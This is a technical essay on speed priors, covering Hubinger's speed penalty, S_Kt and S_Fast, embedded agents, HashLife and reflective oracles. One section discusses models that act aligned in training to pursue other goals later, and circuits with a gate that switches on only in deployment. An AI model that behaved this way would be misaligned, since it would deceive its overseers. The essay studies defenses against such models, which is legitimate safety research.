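Hubinger uses "the speed prior" for a class of penalties. Some count the steps of a Turing machine, either on the slowest input or on average. Others treat the model as a circuit of logic gates and measure the number of gates (its size) or the length of the longest chain of gates between input and output (its depth). Depth measures the time the circuit takes if all its gates can work in parallel.

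These measures can favor different models. Hubinger warns that if the penalty on steps or depth is strong enough, the favored model is a lookup table that stores the right answer for every training input. A commenter on his post replied that this holds for Turing machines but not always for circuit depth. Selecting one of a million entries takes about 20 layers of gates, because each layer can halve the number of candidates. A circuit that only tells whether a number is odd needs far fewer layers, because it can read off the last binary digit. Hubinger answered that he was assuming a task that needs more depth than the table, which he considers a mild assumption for any realistic task.

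The same commenter suggested measuring speed on machines that could physically exist, where gates take up space and signals take time to travel. In three dimensions, the time to reach any entry in a table then grows with the cube root of the number of entries, which is 100 for a million entries. If heat limits how densely we can pack the gates, the time grows with the square root, which is 1,000. Large tables therefore become slow, and the penalty favors them less strongly.

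Lookup tables are an extreme case of a more general problem. Hubinger's example is a model that learns to simulate spheres bouncing in a box. With 100 spheres, checking every pair for collisions takes 4,950 checks. If the spheres mostly collide with their neighbors during training, a model can save most of this work by checking only neighbors, but it will fail once the spheres mix. A length penalty would favor the general rule of checking every pair. The speed penalty makes the model faster at run time but may make its predictions worse. Hubinger expects sufficiently varied training data to reduce the problem.

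The choice of measure also affects which experiments count as evidence. As neural networks get larger, their performance on new data often improves, then gets worse until they can just fit their training data, and then improves again. If small networks count as fast, the fastest network that fits the data is close to the worst point. Hubinger takes this as evidence against penalizing size. Another commenter objected that these experiments vary the networks' width but keep the number of layers fixed, so the speed hardly changes. Hubinger notes that networks with very different proportions of width to depth can perform equally well, so a penalty on depth could still be viable.

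### The hope that deception takes too long

Much of the interest in speed penalties on trained models comes from the worry that a model might behave well during training only so that it can pursue other goals later. Such a model has to work out how to do its task and also why doing it well serves its own goals. A model that just tries to do the task can skip this extra reasoning, so a speed penalty might favor it.

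How much this helps depends on what the penalty measures. If it counts only the steps taken on the slowest input, a model can take that many steps on every easier input without further penalty. A model with a memory may also have to do the extra reasoning only once. If that takes a million steps and the model handles a million inputs, it adds an average of one step per input. Every practical version of the penalty also rewards short programs, so the honest model could lose if it is faster but much longer.

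One of Hubinger's objections concerns models that search for a method before they solve a problem. Suppose one model searches for a million steps and finds a simple method that takes 10,000 steps to run. Another searches for 10 million steps and finds a method that takes only 100. The penalty favors the first model because its total is only 1.01 million steps, even though its method is 100 times slower. Here the penalty does count the search, because the search happens inside the model, so it favors methods that are quick to find. Those methods are probably simple, and Hubinger fears that simple methods are more likely to be deceptive.

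*Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* (2022) compares speed penalties with a penalty on gates whose output never changes during training, which targets deception more directly. In its simplest form, a deceptive circuit would contain a gate that always outputs False during training and outputs True once the model is in use. A penalty on circuit size would count that gate like any other, but a penalty on depth might not count it at all, since the gate can work in parallel with the rest of the circuit.

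Hubinger doubts that a speed prior can solve these problems alone, but thinks that a bias towards speed probably makes models safer overall, perhaps with some loss of performance. People were still discussing the idea in February 2025, when a list of AI safety research that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support linked to his post. Neither this continued interest nor the use of speed penalties in ordinary machine learning is evidence that the penalty works. *Cataloguing Priors in Theory and Practice* notes that engineers often treat such penalties as mere tricks to improve performance, while researchers working on the concepts are often unaware that anyone has used them.

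### Whose steps, on which machine, up to what event

What a "speed prior" penalizes depends on whose steps it counts, on which machine, and up to what event. $S_{Kt}$ counts the steps the hypothesis program takes on the universal machine $U$ until it has printed the last observation.

Running time depends on the machine even when the program does essentially the same job. To check whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by equally many 1s, a Turing machine with one tape needs time proportional to $n\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the string. With a second tape, it needs time proportional to $n$. If we ignore constants, the one-tape machine takes about 20 times as long on a string of a million symbols. Under $S_{Kt}$, this has the same effect as making the program a little over four bits longer.

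The final event matters because some penalties accumulate across outputs and others restart with each one. If a model takes 1,000 steps per answer and gives a million answers, a penalty on its time per answer is still based on 1,000 steps. If a hypothesis program takes 1,000 steps per symbol, the speed prior penalizes its full generation time, which is a billion steps after a million symbols.

| Where the time appears | Whose steps | On which machine | Up to what event |
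|---|---|---|---|
| $S_{Kt}$ and the short formula for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | the hypothesis program | $U$ | it prints the last observation |
| Schmidhuber's postulate | FAST, running all programs | $U$, with FAST's schedule | the string first appears |
| AIS, the speed-prior version of AIXI | the environment program | $U$, given the actions | it prints the last observation and reward |
| Schmidhuber's search for neural networks | the program that writes the weights | an interpreter for a simple programming language | it has written the weights |
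| Speed penalty on a trained model | the model | a Turing machine or a circuit | it answers one input |
| Speed penalty on a reporter | the reporter, without the model it reads | a Turing machine or a circuit | it answers one question |
| Prediction time, which no speed prior counts | the predictor | the predictor's own computer | it gives its probabilities |

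## When the agent's thinking is inside the priced program

No speed prior has a term for prediction time, but the agent's thinking steps still count toward $t(p,x)$ when a hypothesis program must compute the agent's actions before it can print the agent's observations. Whether a program must do this depends on whether the actions affect the observations and whether the program receives the actions as input.

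### A predictor that influences nothing

Suppose a telescope records the brightness of a distant star as one bit per night, and a computer in the observatory predicts each bit. A program that simulates the whole universe can print the record $x$, and its generation time includes the time spent simulating the computer. But another program can print the same bits by simulating only the star, because nothing the computer does affects the starlight. That program takes the same time whether the computer runs for one step or $10^{12}$ steps before each prediction.

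The fastest program for $x$ therefore leaves the predictor out. Slower programs that include it also contribute to $S_{Kt}(x)$, and the predictor's thinking reduces their contributions. But the total can't fall below the weight of the program that simulates only the star. If the predictor's thinking time grows faster than the time needed to simulate the star, Filan and colleagues' result on growing sequences applies, and the share of the weight from programs that include the predictor goes to zero.

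Before that point, program length can matter too. A program may need extra code to specify which part of the universe to simulate. If that code takes 15 bits and makes the program $2^{20}$ times faster, the program's weight rises by a factor of $2^5$ under $S_{Kt}$ but falls by a factor of $2^{10}$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which penalizes length twice. In the observatory example, simulating the rest of the universe is so slow that the computer's thinking makes almost no difference.

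This works only if the predictor is strictly passive. The sequence in the diagonal argument violates this condition, because each of its bits depends on a prediction. If the record included the temperature of the computer's processor, a program would have to compute enough of the computer's activity to get the temperature right.

### An agent whose actions arrive as input

AIS influences its observations, but the speed prior still doesn't count its thinking, because environment programs read its actions as input, as in the earlier chess example. Wyeth and Hutter specify that the machine running such a program is "chronological", meaning it reads the actions only up to turn $t$ before it prints the percept for turn $t$.

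If the chess opponent were a copy of the agent, and no shortcut led to the same moves, an environment program would have to do all of the copy's thinking. The speed prior would count that computation but not the agent's own, even though the agent would run the same code and do just as much thinking. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an environment much larger than the agent may well contain copies of it, and that the agent then no longer has well-defined input and output channels.

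*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes a similar point about measuring the work a language model does. The model often runs inside another program that writes prompts for it and checks its answers. Writing a prompt counts as work if we treat the two as one system, but not if we evaluate the model alone, because the prompt is then input. AIS draws this boundary between the agent and its environment.

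### One program for the agent and its world

An embedded agent has no separate tape that delivers its actions to the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the difference in terms of programs. A dualistic agent assumes that one program describes the environment and another describes the agent, whereas an embedded agent assumes that a single program describes both. If we add a speed penalty to the joint prior that Wyeth and Hutter study, the weight of a history becomes

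$$\sum_{p\,\to\,a_1e_1\ldots a_ne_n}\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,\,a_1e_1\ldots a_ne_n)},$$

where $a_i$ is an action and $e_i$ is the percept that follows it. Here $p$ has to print the actions as well as the percepts, so its generation time includes the steps it needs to produce them.

The program may have to compute the actions even if the sequence contains only percepts. Suppose a robot goes through one of two doors and then sees the room behind it. A program can't print what the robot sees without first computing which door the robot chose.

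In *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), the environment is a universal computer that simulates the agent, carrying out each step of the agent's computation through changes in its own state. A program that runs this environment step by step also runs every step of the agent's thinking. But the speed prior doesn't require a program to produce the observations this way.

### The cheapest way to get the same actions

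A program only has to print the right symbols. Suppose an agent thinks for $10^{12}$ steps each turn and then always presses the left button. A short program can produce "left" every turn in a few steps, without doing any of the agent's thinking. The speed prior therefore hardly penalizes this agent's thinking.

The answer changes if the data include the agent's thoughts. If $x$ recorded the agent's entire memory after every step, a program that only produced "left" would not fit the data. Schmidhuber considers observers whose thoughts are part of the data, and argues that the most likely instances of an observer depend on the fastest way to compute that observer.

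Most agents behave less predictably than the one with the button. For these agents, a faster program may exist but take many more bits to write down. Sunehag describes this trade-off in general terms and gives a chess example. Researchers trained a neural network on the values that a chess engine's search assigned to moves, and the network can play strongly without searching.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine takes $10^{12}$ steps per move and the network takes $10^9$, but the network needs a million bits of settings. Even if both always chose the same moves, the network would be a worse explanation under $S_{Kt}$, because its speed saves only about 10 bits while its settings add a million. A shortcut helps only if it saves more bits in time than it adds in length. The program that always produces "left" meets this condition because it is both shorter and faster than the agent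 it replaces. For an agent with complicated behavior, the best explanation may be a program that runs the agent's own algorithm.

### Updating every cell or skipping the regular parts

The computation time that thinking takes also depends on how a program simulates the world. One example is Conway's Game of Life, where people have built working computers out of cells on the grid. Tomas Rokicki's 2006 article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, starts with the simplest simulator, which counts every cell's live neighbors at each tick and writes each cell's new state into a second copy of the grid.

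This simulator needs a million updates per tick for a grid of a million cells, whatever those cells are doing. If a computer on the grid occupies 10,000 cells, simulating it takes 10,000 updates per tick whether it is thinking or idle.

Thinking then adds to the simulator's computation only if it delays the next observation. If an observation arrives every 1,000 ticks, the simulator makes a billion updates per observation however much the agent thinks. If the next observation arrives only after the agent acts, and the agent thinks for a million ticks first, the simulator makes a trillion updates.

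Schmidhuber considers it a reasonable guess that our universe is among the fastest to compute, and suggests that it might run on simple processors that each interact with only a few neighbors. If each processor did the same amount of work per tick, simulating a brain would take no more computation than simulating a stone that took up the same number of processors.

Other simulators save work by skipping regular regions. HashLife, which Bill Gosper invented, works as follows.

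1. It divides the grid into squares, each made of four smaller squares, down to single cells.
2. It stores squares with identical contents only once, even if they appear in many places or at different times.
3. For each square, it works out what the central part will look like some time later, and stores the answer.
4. When the same square appears again, it looks up the stored answer.

For example, a square of 1,024 by 1,024 cells determines the contents of its central 512 by 512 cells for the next 256 ticks, because no cell outside the square can affect the center sooner. Computing the result cell by cell takes up to 268 million updates. If HashLife has already stored the result for that square, retrieving it takes a single lookup.

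An idle computer that cycles through the same few states therefore takes little computation to simulate with HashLife. A computer whose memory keeps changing in new ways produces squares that HashLife hasn't processed before, so HashLife has to calculate what happens to them. The instructions for Golly, a program for running such grids, warn that HashLife "performs very poorly on highly chaotic patterns". The computation needed to simulate an agent's thinking depends on how irregular that thinking is. If the agent counts to a trillion or repeats the same calculation, a simulator like HashLife may be able to reuse most of its earlier work.

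The speed prior includes both the simple simulator and HashLife, which needs more code. Rokicki used HashLife to run patterns for trillions of ticks as they grew to billions of cells. Updating a billion cells for a trillion ticks takes roughly $10^{21}$ (about $2^{70}$) updates. Even if HashLife did all of this in one step, its speed would offset only about 70 bits of extra code under $S_{Kt}$, or 35 under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. If its extra code were longer than that, the simple simulator would still get more weight.

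The speed prior could still favor HashLife on a much longer history with enough repetition. HashLife's extra code has a fixed length, and Dr. Dobb's reports that on most patterns its speed grows exponentially after a slow start. Simpler shortcuts, such as not updating empty regions, take less code. So whether the speed prior penalizes thinking more than idling depends on the world, the length of the history and the universal machine $U$.

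### The cost of a trillion steps of thought

To see how large the penalty can be, suppose that for each observation a program spends $10^6$ steps on the world and $10^{12}$ on the agent's thinking, as a simulator might if it skips the regular parts of the world. These numbers are illustrative. The calculations below are worked examples, not published results, but they use only the formulas for $S_{Kt}$ and $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

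After $n$ observations, the program has taken about $n\cdot10^{12}$ steps. If the agent acted without thinking, it would have taken $n\cdot10^6$. Both priors divide a program's weight by its running time, so thinking reduces the weight by a factor of

$$\frac{n\,(10^{12}+10^6)}{n\cdot10^6}\approx10^6\approx2^{20}.$$

The number of observations cancels out. The agent's thinking therefore costs about 20 bits once, and not 20 bits per observation.

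| Observations | log₂ of running time without thinking | log₂ of running time with thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | about 40 | about 20 |
| 1,000 | about 30 | about 50 | about 20 |
| 1,000,000 | about 40 | about 60 | about 20 |

Thinking a thousand times longer about every action would add only another 10 bits. A single thought that is long compared with the history so far lowers the weight again, and with it the chance of a next observation.

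A program can avoid these 20 bits if it contains a list of the agent's actions instead of computing them. Suppose the agent has 1,000 bits of code and two possible actions per turn, and that no program can predict its actions more efficiently than by running this code. Simulating the agent adds 1,000 bits to the program's length and 20 bits for the extra time. Listing its actions adds one bit per action and almost no time. The program doesn't have to store the length of the list, because a monotone machine can read each action from the program when it needs it.

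Under $S_{Kt}$, simulating the agent is cheaper when

$$1{,}000+20<n,$$

which happens after about 1,020 actions. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, length counts twice and time counts once, so the condition is

$$2\cdot1{,}000+20<2n,$$

which holds after about 1,010 actions. Until then, the list is the cheapest way to reproduce the agent's actions, and the thinking costs nothing. After 500 actions, for example, the list adds 500 bits under $S_{Kt}$ and the simulation adds 1,020. After 1,100 actions the simulation leads by 80 bits, and its lead grows by one bit with every further action.

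In this example, the agent's code accounts for 1,000 of the 1,020 bits, so it matters far more than the agent's thinking. Under $S_{Kt}$, the thinking would have to make the program $2^{1000}$ times slower to add as many bits as the code does.

The crossover point depends on how predictable the actions are. If the agent presses left 90 percent of the time and there is no further pattern, a good code needs only about 0.47 bits per action. Under $S_{Kt}$, simulating the agent then becomes better than encoding its actions only after about 2,200 actions. If the agent always presses left, simulating it never becomes better.

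The crossover comes much earlier if the laws and starting state of the world already produce the agent, as they would if it had evolved there. The program then needs no extra bits for the agent's code, which leaves only the 20 bits for its thinking. Simulating the agent therefore carries the smaller penalty after about 20 actions under $S_{Kt}$ and about 10 under $S_{\text{Fast}}$.

The penalty stays at 20 bits only if the agent thinks for about the same time before each action. If its thinking time doubles with every observation, the total running time also roughly doubles, which adds another bit to the penalty each time. Listing a binary action also takes one bit, so under $S_{Kt}$ the simulation would not save enough bits to offset its 1,000 bits of code in any realistic history. An agent that uses FAST to predict patternless data roughly quadruples its thinking time with each observed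 bit. Simulating this agent's thinking adds about two bits per observation under $S_{Kt}$, so the list takes fewer bits throughout.

### Do free actions favor dualistic hypotheses?

AIS gives the actions to every environment program, including any that could have computed them. Suppose two programs have printed the right percepts so far. One simulates the world and reads the agent's actions from its input. The other ignores its input and computes the actions using the agent's 1,000 bits of code. The second program is 1,000 bits longer and a million times slower, so its weight under $S_{Kt}$ is smaller by a factor of $2^{1020}$. Further actions can't close the gap, because the first program reads them all from its input.

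In this example, supplying the actions as input, rather than requiring the program to compute them, favors the dualistic hypothesis mostly because its program is shorter. The Solomonoff prior $M$, which ignores running time, already favors the dualistic program by a factor of $2^{1000}$.

The embedded program can also have the higher weight. If the world's laws already produce the agent, the dualistic program needs extra code to replace the agent's decisions with the actions it reads as input. If this code takes 50 bits, the embedded program is 50 bits shorter but still a million times slower. Its weight is higher by a factor of $2^{50}$ under $M$, $2^{30}$ under $S_{Kt}$ and $2^{80}$ under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. The speed penalty moves the odds 20 bits towards the dualistic program, which isn't enough to put it ahead.

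But the embedded program is little use for planning in AIS, because it ignores its input and so predicts the same percepts whichever action the agent considers. If the agent considers pressing the other button, the program still predicts what happens after the button it predicted the agent would press.

The comparison is fairer if both hypotheses must account for the same data. Wyeth and Hutter turn an environment that takes actions as input into a distribution over whole histories by treating every possible action as equally likely. With two possible actions, this adds a penalty of one bit per action to the dualistic hypothesis, just as the list does. Under $S_{Kt}$, the embedded program with 1,000 bits of agent code then overtakes the dualistic hypothesis after about 1,020 actions.

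A dualist can do better by pairing the environment program with a separate program for the agent. Wyeth and Hutter define a mixture of such pairs and show that the joint prior gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this mixture gives it. Their result is for priors without a speed penalty. A speed penalty would also apply to the time the agent program spends computing actions, even though that program is separate from the environment program. So dualistic hypotheses avoid the penalty on thinking only when they receive the actions as input instead of computing them.

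A drawback of including the actions in the data is that the agent's own behavior becomes evidence about its environment. Suppose two joint programs start with equal weight. One gives a 90 percent chance that the agent presses left each time, and the other gives 50 percent. If the agent presses left ten times, those actions multiply the first program's weight relative to the second's by $(0.9/0.5)^{10}$, or about 357. The first program's predictions about the environment also get that much more weight, even if they are no better than the second's. AIXI and AIS avoid this because their programs don't have to predict the actions.

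Wyeth and Hutter also prove that predicting the actions can interfere with learning. They consider an environment that returns each binary action as the reward. The usual AIXI prior learns this rule whatever the agent does. With the joint prior, there is an uncomputable sequence of actions for which the predictions never settle on the rule. With Solomonoff normalization, the joint prior does learn every deterministic environment of this kind. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments that involve chance, and whether an agent using the joint prior would ever choose the actions that make it fail.

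They also mention using joint programs but updating their weights only on how well they predict the percepts. In the example with ten presses, neither program would then gain weight from having predicted the agent's behavior. This mixture gives every sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the usual AIXI prior gives it, so it keeps AIXI's learning guarantees. A speed penalty would still count the agent's thinking whenever the programs compute the actions, because that computation takes just as long when the weights ignore how well the programs predict the actions.

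## Whether an agent can predict a universe that contains it

A program that simulates a world containing an agent may have to compute the agent's thinking before it can print what the agent sees next. To find out what that program predicts, the agent has to run the program, which then has to run the agent. The argument below derives the consequences for an agent that searches for hypotheses with FAST. It is not a published result, but it uses only the definitions of FAST and the two speed priors.

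### Running the true program past one's own decision

Let $p^*$ be a program that simulates the whole world, including the agent, and prints the agent's observations. Let $f(n)$ be the time it takes to print the first $n$ observations. Suppose that $p^*$ takes at least one step to simulate each step the agent takes, that the agent finishes its search before it acts, and that observation $n+1$ depends on the action.

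1. After $n$ observations, the agent wants to know what $p^*$ predicts for observation $n+1$. The program prints this after $f(n+1)$ steps.
2. FAST doesn't run $p^*$ for that long until phase $|p^*|+\log f(n+1)$. In that phase, each of the $2^{|p^*|}$ strings as long as $p^*$ gets at least $f(n+1)$ steps.
3. The agent acts, and the world responds with observation $n+1$.
4. To print that observation, $p^*$ has to simulate the search that came before the action. Its generation time is therefore at least

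$$f(n+1)\;\ge\;f(n)+2^{|p^*|}f(n+1).$$

No finite value of $f(n+1)$ satisfies this, because the right-hand side is always larger. Either the agent searches forever and observation $n+1$ never arrives, or the agent acts before $p^*$ prints its prediction.

An agent that calculates $S_{\text{Fast}}$ to a fixed accuracy always acts, because the stopping rule ends its search. Suppose it stops after $k$ phases, when the missing part $2^{-k}$ is at most ε times the total it has found. It has then taken at least $2^k$ steps, and $p^*$ has to simulate all of them, so $f(n+1)$ is greater than $2^k$. The contribution of $p^*$ to the prior is at most $2\cdot2^{-2|p^*|}/f(n+1)$, which gives

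$$\text{share of } p^* \text{ in } S_{\text{Fast}}(x_{1:n+1})\;<\;2^{\,1-2|p^*|}\,\varepsilon.$$

For a 10-bit program and an accuracy of 1 percent, the share is less than one part in 52 million. The agent loses almost no accuracy by leaving $p^*$ out, because the prior gives $p^*$ almost no weight. The same holds for any program that simulates the agent's calculation step by step. The agent can therefore calculate the speed prior correctly and still learn almost nothing from the program that describes its world.

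The economist Ken Binmore described a similar obstacle for players in a game who know each other's programs. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes his claim that a universal machine can predict its opponents, but cannot do so perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". If two players each run the other's program to find out what it will do, both run forever.

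### Checking the true program on the past

The agent might settle for less and search each turn only until $p^*$ has printed the observations so far. This takes at least $2^{|p^*|}f(n)$ steps, so

$$f(n+1)\;\ge\;f(n)+2^{|p^*|}f(n).$$

This inequality has solutions, but in all of them $f$ grows by a factor of more than $2^{|p^*|}$ per observation. Both speed priors divide a program's weight by its running time, so $p^*$ loses at least $|p^*|$ bits of weight with each observation.

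The comparison program finds no pattern in the observations. It consists of 20 bits of code followed by the observations, which it copies to the output at three steps per bit. Each observation lowers the program's weight by about as many bits as the observation contains. The table shows each program's length plus the logarithm of its running time, so a lower number means more weight under $S_{Kt}$. It assumes an unrealistically short $p^*$ of 10 bits that prints the first observation in 1,024 steps.

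| Observations | True program | Copying program, 1 bit per observation | Copying program, 16 bits per observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 20 | 23 | 42 |
| 2 | at least 30 | 25 | 59 |
| 5 | at least 60 | 29 | 108 |
| 10 | at least 110 | 35 | 189 |

With one-bit observations, the copying program overtakes the true program at the second observation and is ahead by at least 75 bits at the tenth. By then, the agent and its world have run for at least $2^{100}$ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. With 16-bit observations, the true program may stay ahead. Under $S_{Kt}$, the copying program wins in the long run whenever an observation contains fewer bits than $p^*$. $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts the copied bits twice, so the copying program is certain to win only if an observation contains fewer than half as many bits as $p^*$.

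A camera image contains millions of bits, but a program that runs faster than the true one doesn't have to list them all. It can explain part of the image and list only the rest. One such program keeps the laws of the world and replaces the agent's deliberation with a list of its actions, at one bit per binary action. This program stays fast if nothing else happens in the world while the agent thinks. The agent can then learn how its surroundings work, although it has no useful explanation of its own behavior. If the rest of the world keeps changing while the agent thinks, a program has to simulate those changes as well or find a way to skip them.

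### How much depends on the assumptions

The contradiction doesn't require an exhaustive search. Suppose someone gives the agent $p^*$, and it has already simulated the world up to observation $n$. It still needs $f(n+1)-f(n)$ further steps to reach the next observation. The world's total would then be

$$f(n)+\bigl(f(n+1)-f(n)\bigr)=f(n+1)$$

before the agent had even acted. A single further step is enough for a contradiction, and carrying out the action takes at least one.

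When the agent only checks the past, the search matters a lot. An agent that knows $p^*$ and reruns it from the beginning every turn at least doubles $f$ each time, so $p^*$ loses one bit per observation. An agent that keeps its simulation going only has to simulate the latest turn. If each simulated step takes one step, and everything else takes 1,000 steps per turn, the turns take 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 steps and so on. After 1,000 observations the total is about 500 million steps, compared with one million if the agent did no checking. This lowers the weight of $p^*$ by only about 9 bits in total.

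| What the agent does before each action | Effect on $f$ | Loss of weight for $p^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| Runs $p^*$ to the next observation | no finite solution | |
| Runs FAST until $p^*$ has printed the past | grows by a factor of more than $2^{\lvert p^*\rvert}$ per observation | at least $\lvert p^*\rvert$ bits per observation |
| Knows $p^*$, reruns it from the start | at least doubles per observation | at least 1 bit per observation |
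| Knows $p^*$, continues its simulation at 1,000 steps per simulated step | eventually grows about a thousandfold per observation | about 10 bits per observation |
| Knows $p^*$, continues its simulation at one step per simulated step | grows with the square of $n$ | about $\log n$ bits in total |

A better search than FAST would fall somewhere between these cases. It could save its work between turns and drop every program that has printed a wrong bit, but it couldn't drop a program just because it hasn't printed anything yet.

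The agent also needs enough memory. A 100-bit program fits into a small computer, but running it may require storing the state of the whole world. Unless that state has a compact description, an agent smaller than its world, like Emmy, doesn't have enough memory to simulate it, however long it waits.

The assumption that $p^*$ simulates the agent step by step can be wrong in a way that helps the agent. When the agent reruns the past, it repeats a calculation that $p^*$ has already done. A program that recognized this could copy the earlier result. If this took 50 extra bits of code and saved one bit per observation, the longer program would be favored after 50 observations. A shortcut for predicting the agent's future actions works only if some quick method predicts them and the agent doesn't contradict it. An agent that runs the shortcut and then does the opposite makes the prediction wrong,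 as in the diagonal argument.

The obstacle also disappears if the action doesn't affect the next observation, as with the telescope, or affects observations only after a delay. If an action takes ten turns to have any effect, a program can print the next nine observations without computing what the agent is about to do.

Even when the effect is immediate, the agent can predict what would happen after each action without working out which one it will choose. Fallenstein and colleagues describe this method for a robot in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells like the Game of Life. The robot simulates the world with the output signal of its decision-making part replaced first by 0 and then by 1, so it never has to simulate its own current deliberation. This requires the robot to know which part of the world carries its output. The method can also run forever if the world contains a second robot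 that predicts the first one in the same way, because the two simulations can keep calling each other.

### Simulations that run behind their own world

This seems to conflict with Schmidhuber's claim that an observer inside a universe can rerun all universes with only a constant slowdown. He concludes that a Great Programmer who runs all universes has no advantage over certain programmers who live in them.

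The two claims agree because a simulation that is slower than its universe by a constant factor eventually reaches every moment in that universe's history, but only after the moment has happened. Suppose an observer starts a simulation at the beginning of the universe and it runs 1,000 times slower than the universe. When the universe completes its trillionth step, the simulation completes its billionth. By the time the simulation completes its trillionth step, the universe has completed a quadrillion. The gap keeps growing, so the simulation never catches up to the present.

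For FAST, the constant is about $2^{|p|}$ for a program $p$. Suppose a universe has a 100-bit program, and a computer inside it runs as many steps per second as the whole universe does. The computer would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years to reproduce the universe's first second.

The agent in the earlier argument waits for its search to finish before every action, so its $f$ grows exponentially. Schmidhuber's observer doesn't have to stop living while the machine runs. If the agent likewise ran FAST in the background and acted on whatever it had found so far, $f$ would grow at its normal rate and $p^*$ would keep most of its weight. But the agent would have checked $p^*$ on only a tiny part of its history. With a 10-bit $p^*$ and observations at regular intervals, it would have checked at most about 1,000 of its first million observations. With a 100-bit $p^*$, it would have to wait for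 about $10^{30}$ observations before it could check one.

So an agent of this kind can either keep up with the present or check the true program against all the data, but not both. An agent that knows the program in advance avoids the factor of $2^{|p^*|}$, but not the delay.

### The grain of truth

Game theorists have studied a related problem without counting computation steps. A Bayesian learner can be sure of learning only what its prior includes. A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players use. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that in infinitely repeated games, players with such priors who always choose the best action according to their beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

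It is hard to find a large set of strategies for which this works, because the best response to a belief about the set may lie outside it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect every turn. Suppose each possible strategy cooperates until a certain turn, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whatever probabilities a player gives these strategies, the best response is also a strategy of this kind. If we add Tit for Tat, which repeats the opponent's last action, the best response to some beliefs lies outside the set.

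AIXI has the same problem with itself, since none of its hypotheses can compute its actions. Wyeth and Hutter call this situation "unrealizable". For their variant that predicts actions and percepts together, they therefore treat the actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

The speed prior solves part of this problem. An agent that calculates $S_{\text{Fast}}$ to a fixed accuracy is computable. If its environment is computable too, some program prints the agent's entire history. That program is one of the hypotheses and has positive weight after any number of observations. But guarantees for Bayesian learners usually need the true program's weight to stay above some fixed positive number, as it does under the Solomonoff prior $M$, and under a speed prior it goes to zero. The predictor still learns if the program's running time is polynomial. If the agent waits for FAST before every action,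 however, the weight falls exponentially, and the earlier error bound allows an error on every bit.

### Oracles that answer without running the program

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the regress with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs, including ones that use the same oracle. A program gives the oracle a machine and a probability $p$ to find out whether the machine outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer correctly unless the true probability equals $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

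The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a machine that queries the oracle on whether the machine is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the two outputs are equally likely, and either answer is allowed.

An agent can use such an oracle to choose an action with a single query. Suppose action 0 is worth 0.8 to the agent and action 1 is worth 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. We define a machine that outputs 1 with probability

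$$\frac{0.6-0.8+1}{2}=0.4,$$

and ask the oracle whether this is more than one half. The answer is no, which the agent reads as "take action 0". In general the machine gets the two values by simulating the world with each action, and the world may contain other agents that make queries of their own. This doesn't cause a loop, because each agent asks one question and acts on the answer. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the oracle's random answers make both players choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

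Leike and colleagues use these oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the corresponding environments include some that contain other Bayesian agents of equal power. A grain of truth still doesn't guarantee good behavior in an unknown environment, because an agent may never try an action it wrongly believes is disastrous. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. Agents that do this come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies the same tools to build an agent with consistent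 beliefs about its own policy.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues give an algorithm whose answers converge to a reflective oracle's. At level $k$ it considers tables of answers to the first $k$ queries, where each answer is a probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in these queries for at most $k$ steps and checks whether the table is consistent with what they do. Then it tries to extend the table to level $k+1$. At level 10 there are $1{,}025^{10}$ possible tables, or about $10^{30}$, although the search needn't visit them all. We can stop the algorithm at any time and use its current answers, but we don't know how close they are to the final ones.

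The step limit in this algorithm applies to calculating the oracle and does not affect the weights of the hypotheses. Unlike a speed prior, the prior in Leike and colleagues' work gives each hypothesis a fixed weight, and it can be any prior that a program can approximate from below.

### Universal agents inside their own hypotheses

Wyeth and Hutter consider the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agency. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its own actions can come from one of its hypotheses. They add that it is still a "computationally unbounded model of intelligence" and that it isn't clear how it would treat self-improvement. The joint prior in their own analysis also doesn't penalize programs for running time.

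In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe. The set of universes should contain every computable one and every one that combines a computable environment with agents who reason about that same set. No set of ordinary programs can meet this requirement if the agents weigh programs as the Solomonoff prior does, because such agents aren't computable.

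The paper's solution is an oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictions. A program can ask whether the probability that the next bit is 1, given the history so far, is greater than $p$. This probability comes from a weighted average over all programs that can query the oracle, so the oracle's answers must be consistent with their own effects on these programs. The paper proves that such an oracle exists. A program can estimate a probability to within about a thousandth in ten queries by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

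Each program must compute an upper limit on its queries for a given output bit before it makes any of them. This limit is the closest the construction comes to counting computation, but it doesn't affect the weights. A program with a limit of a billion queries per bit has the same weight as an equally complex one with a limit of one. The number of steps a program takes between queries is unlimited.

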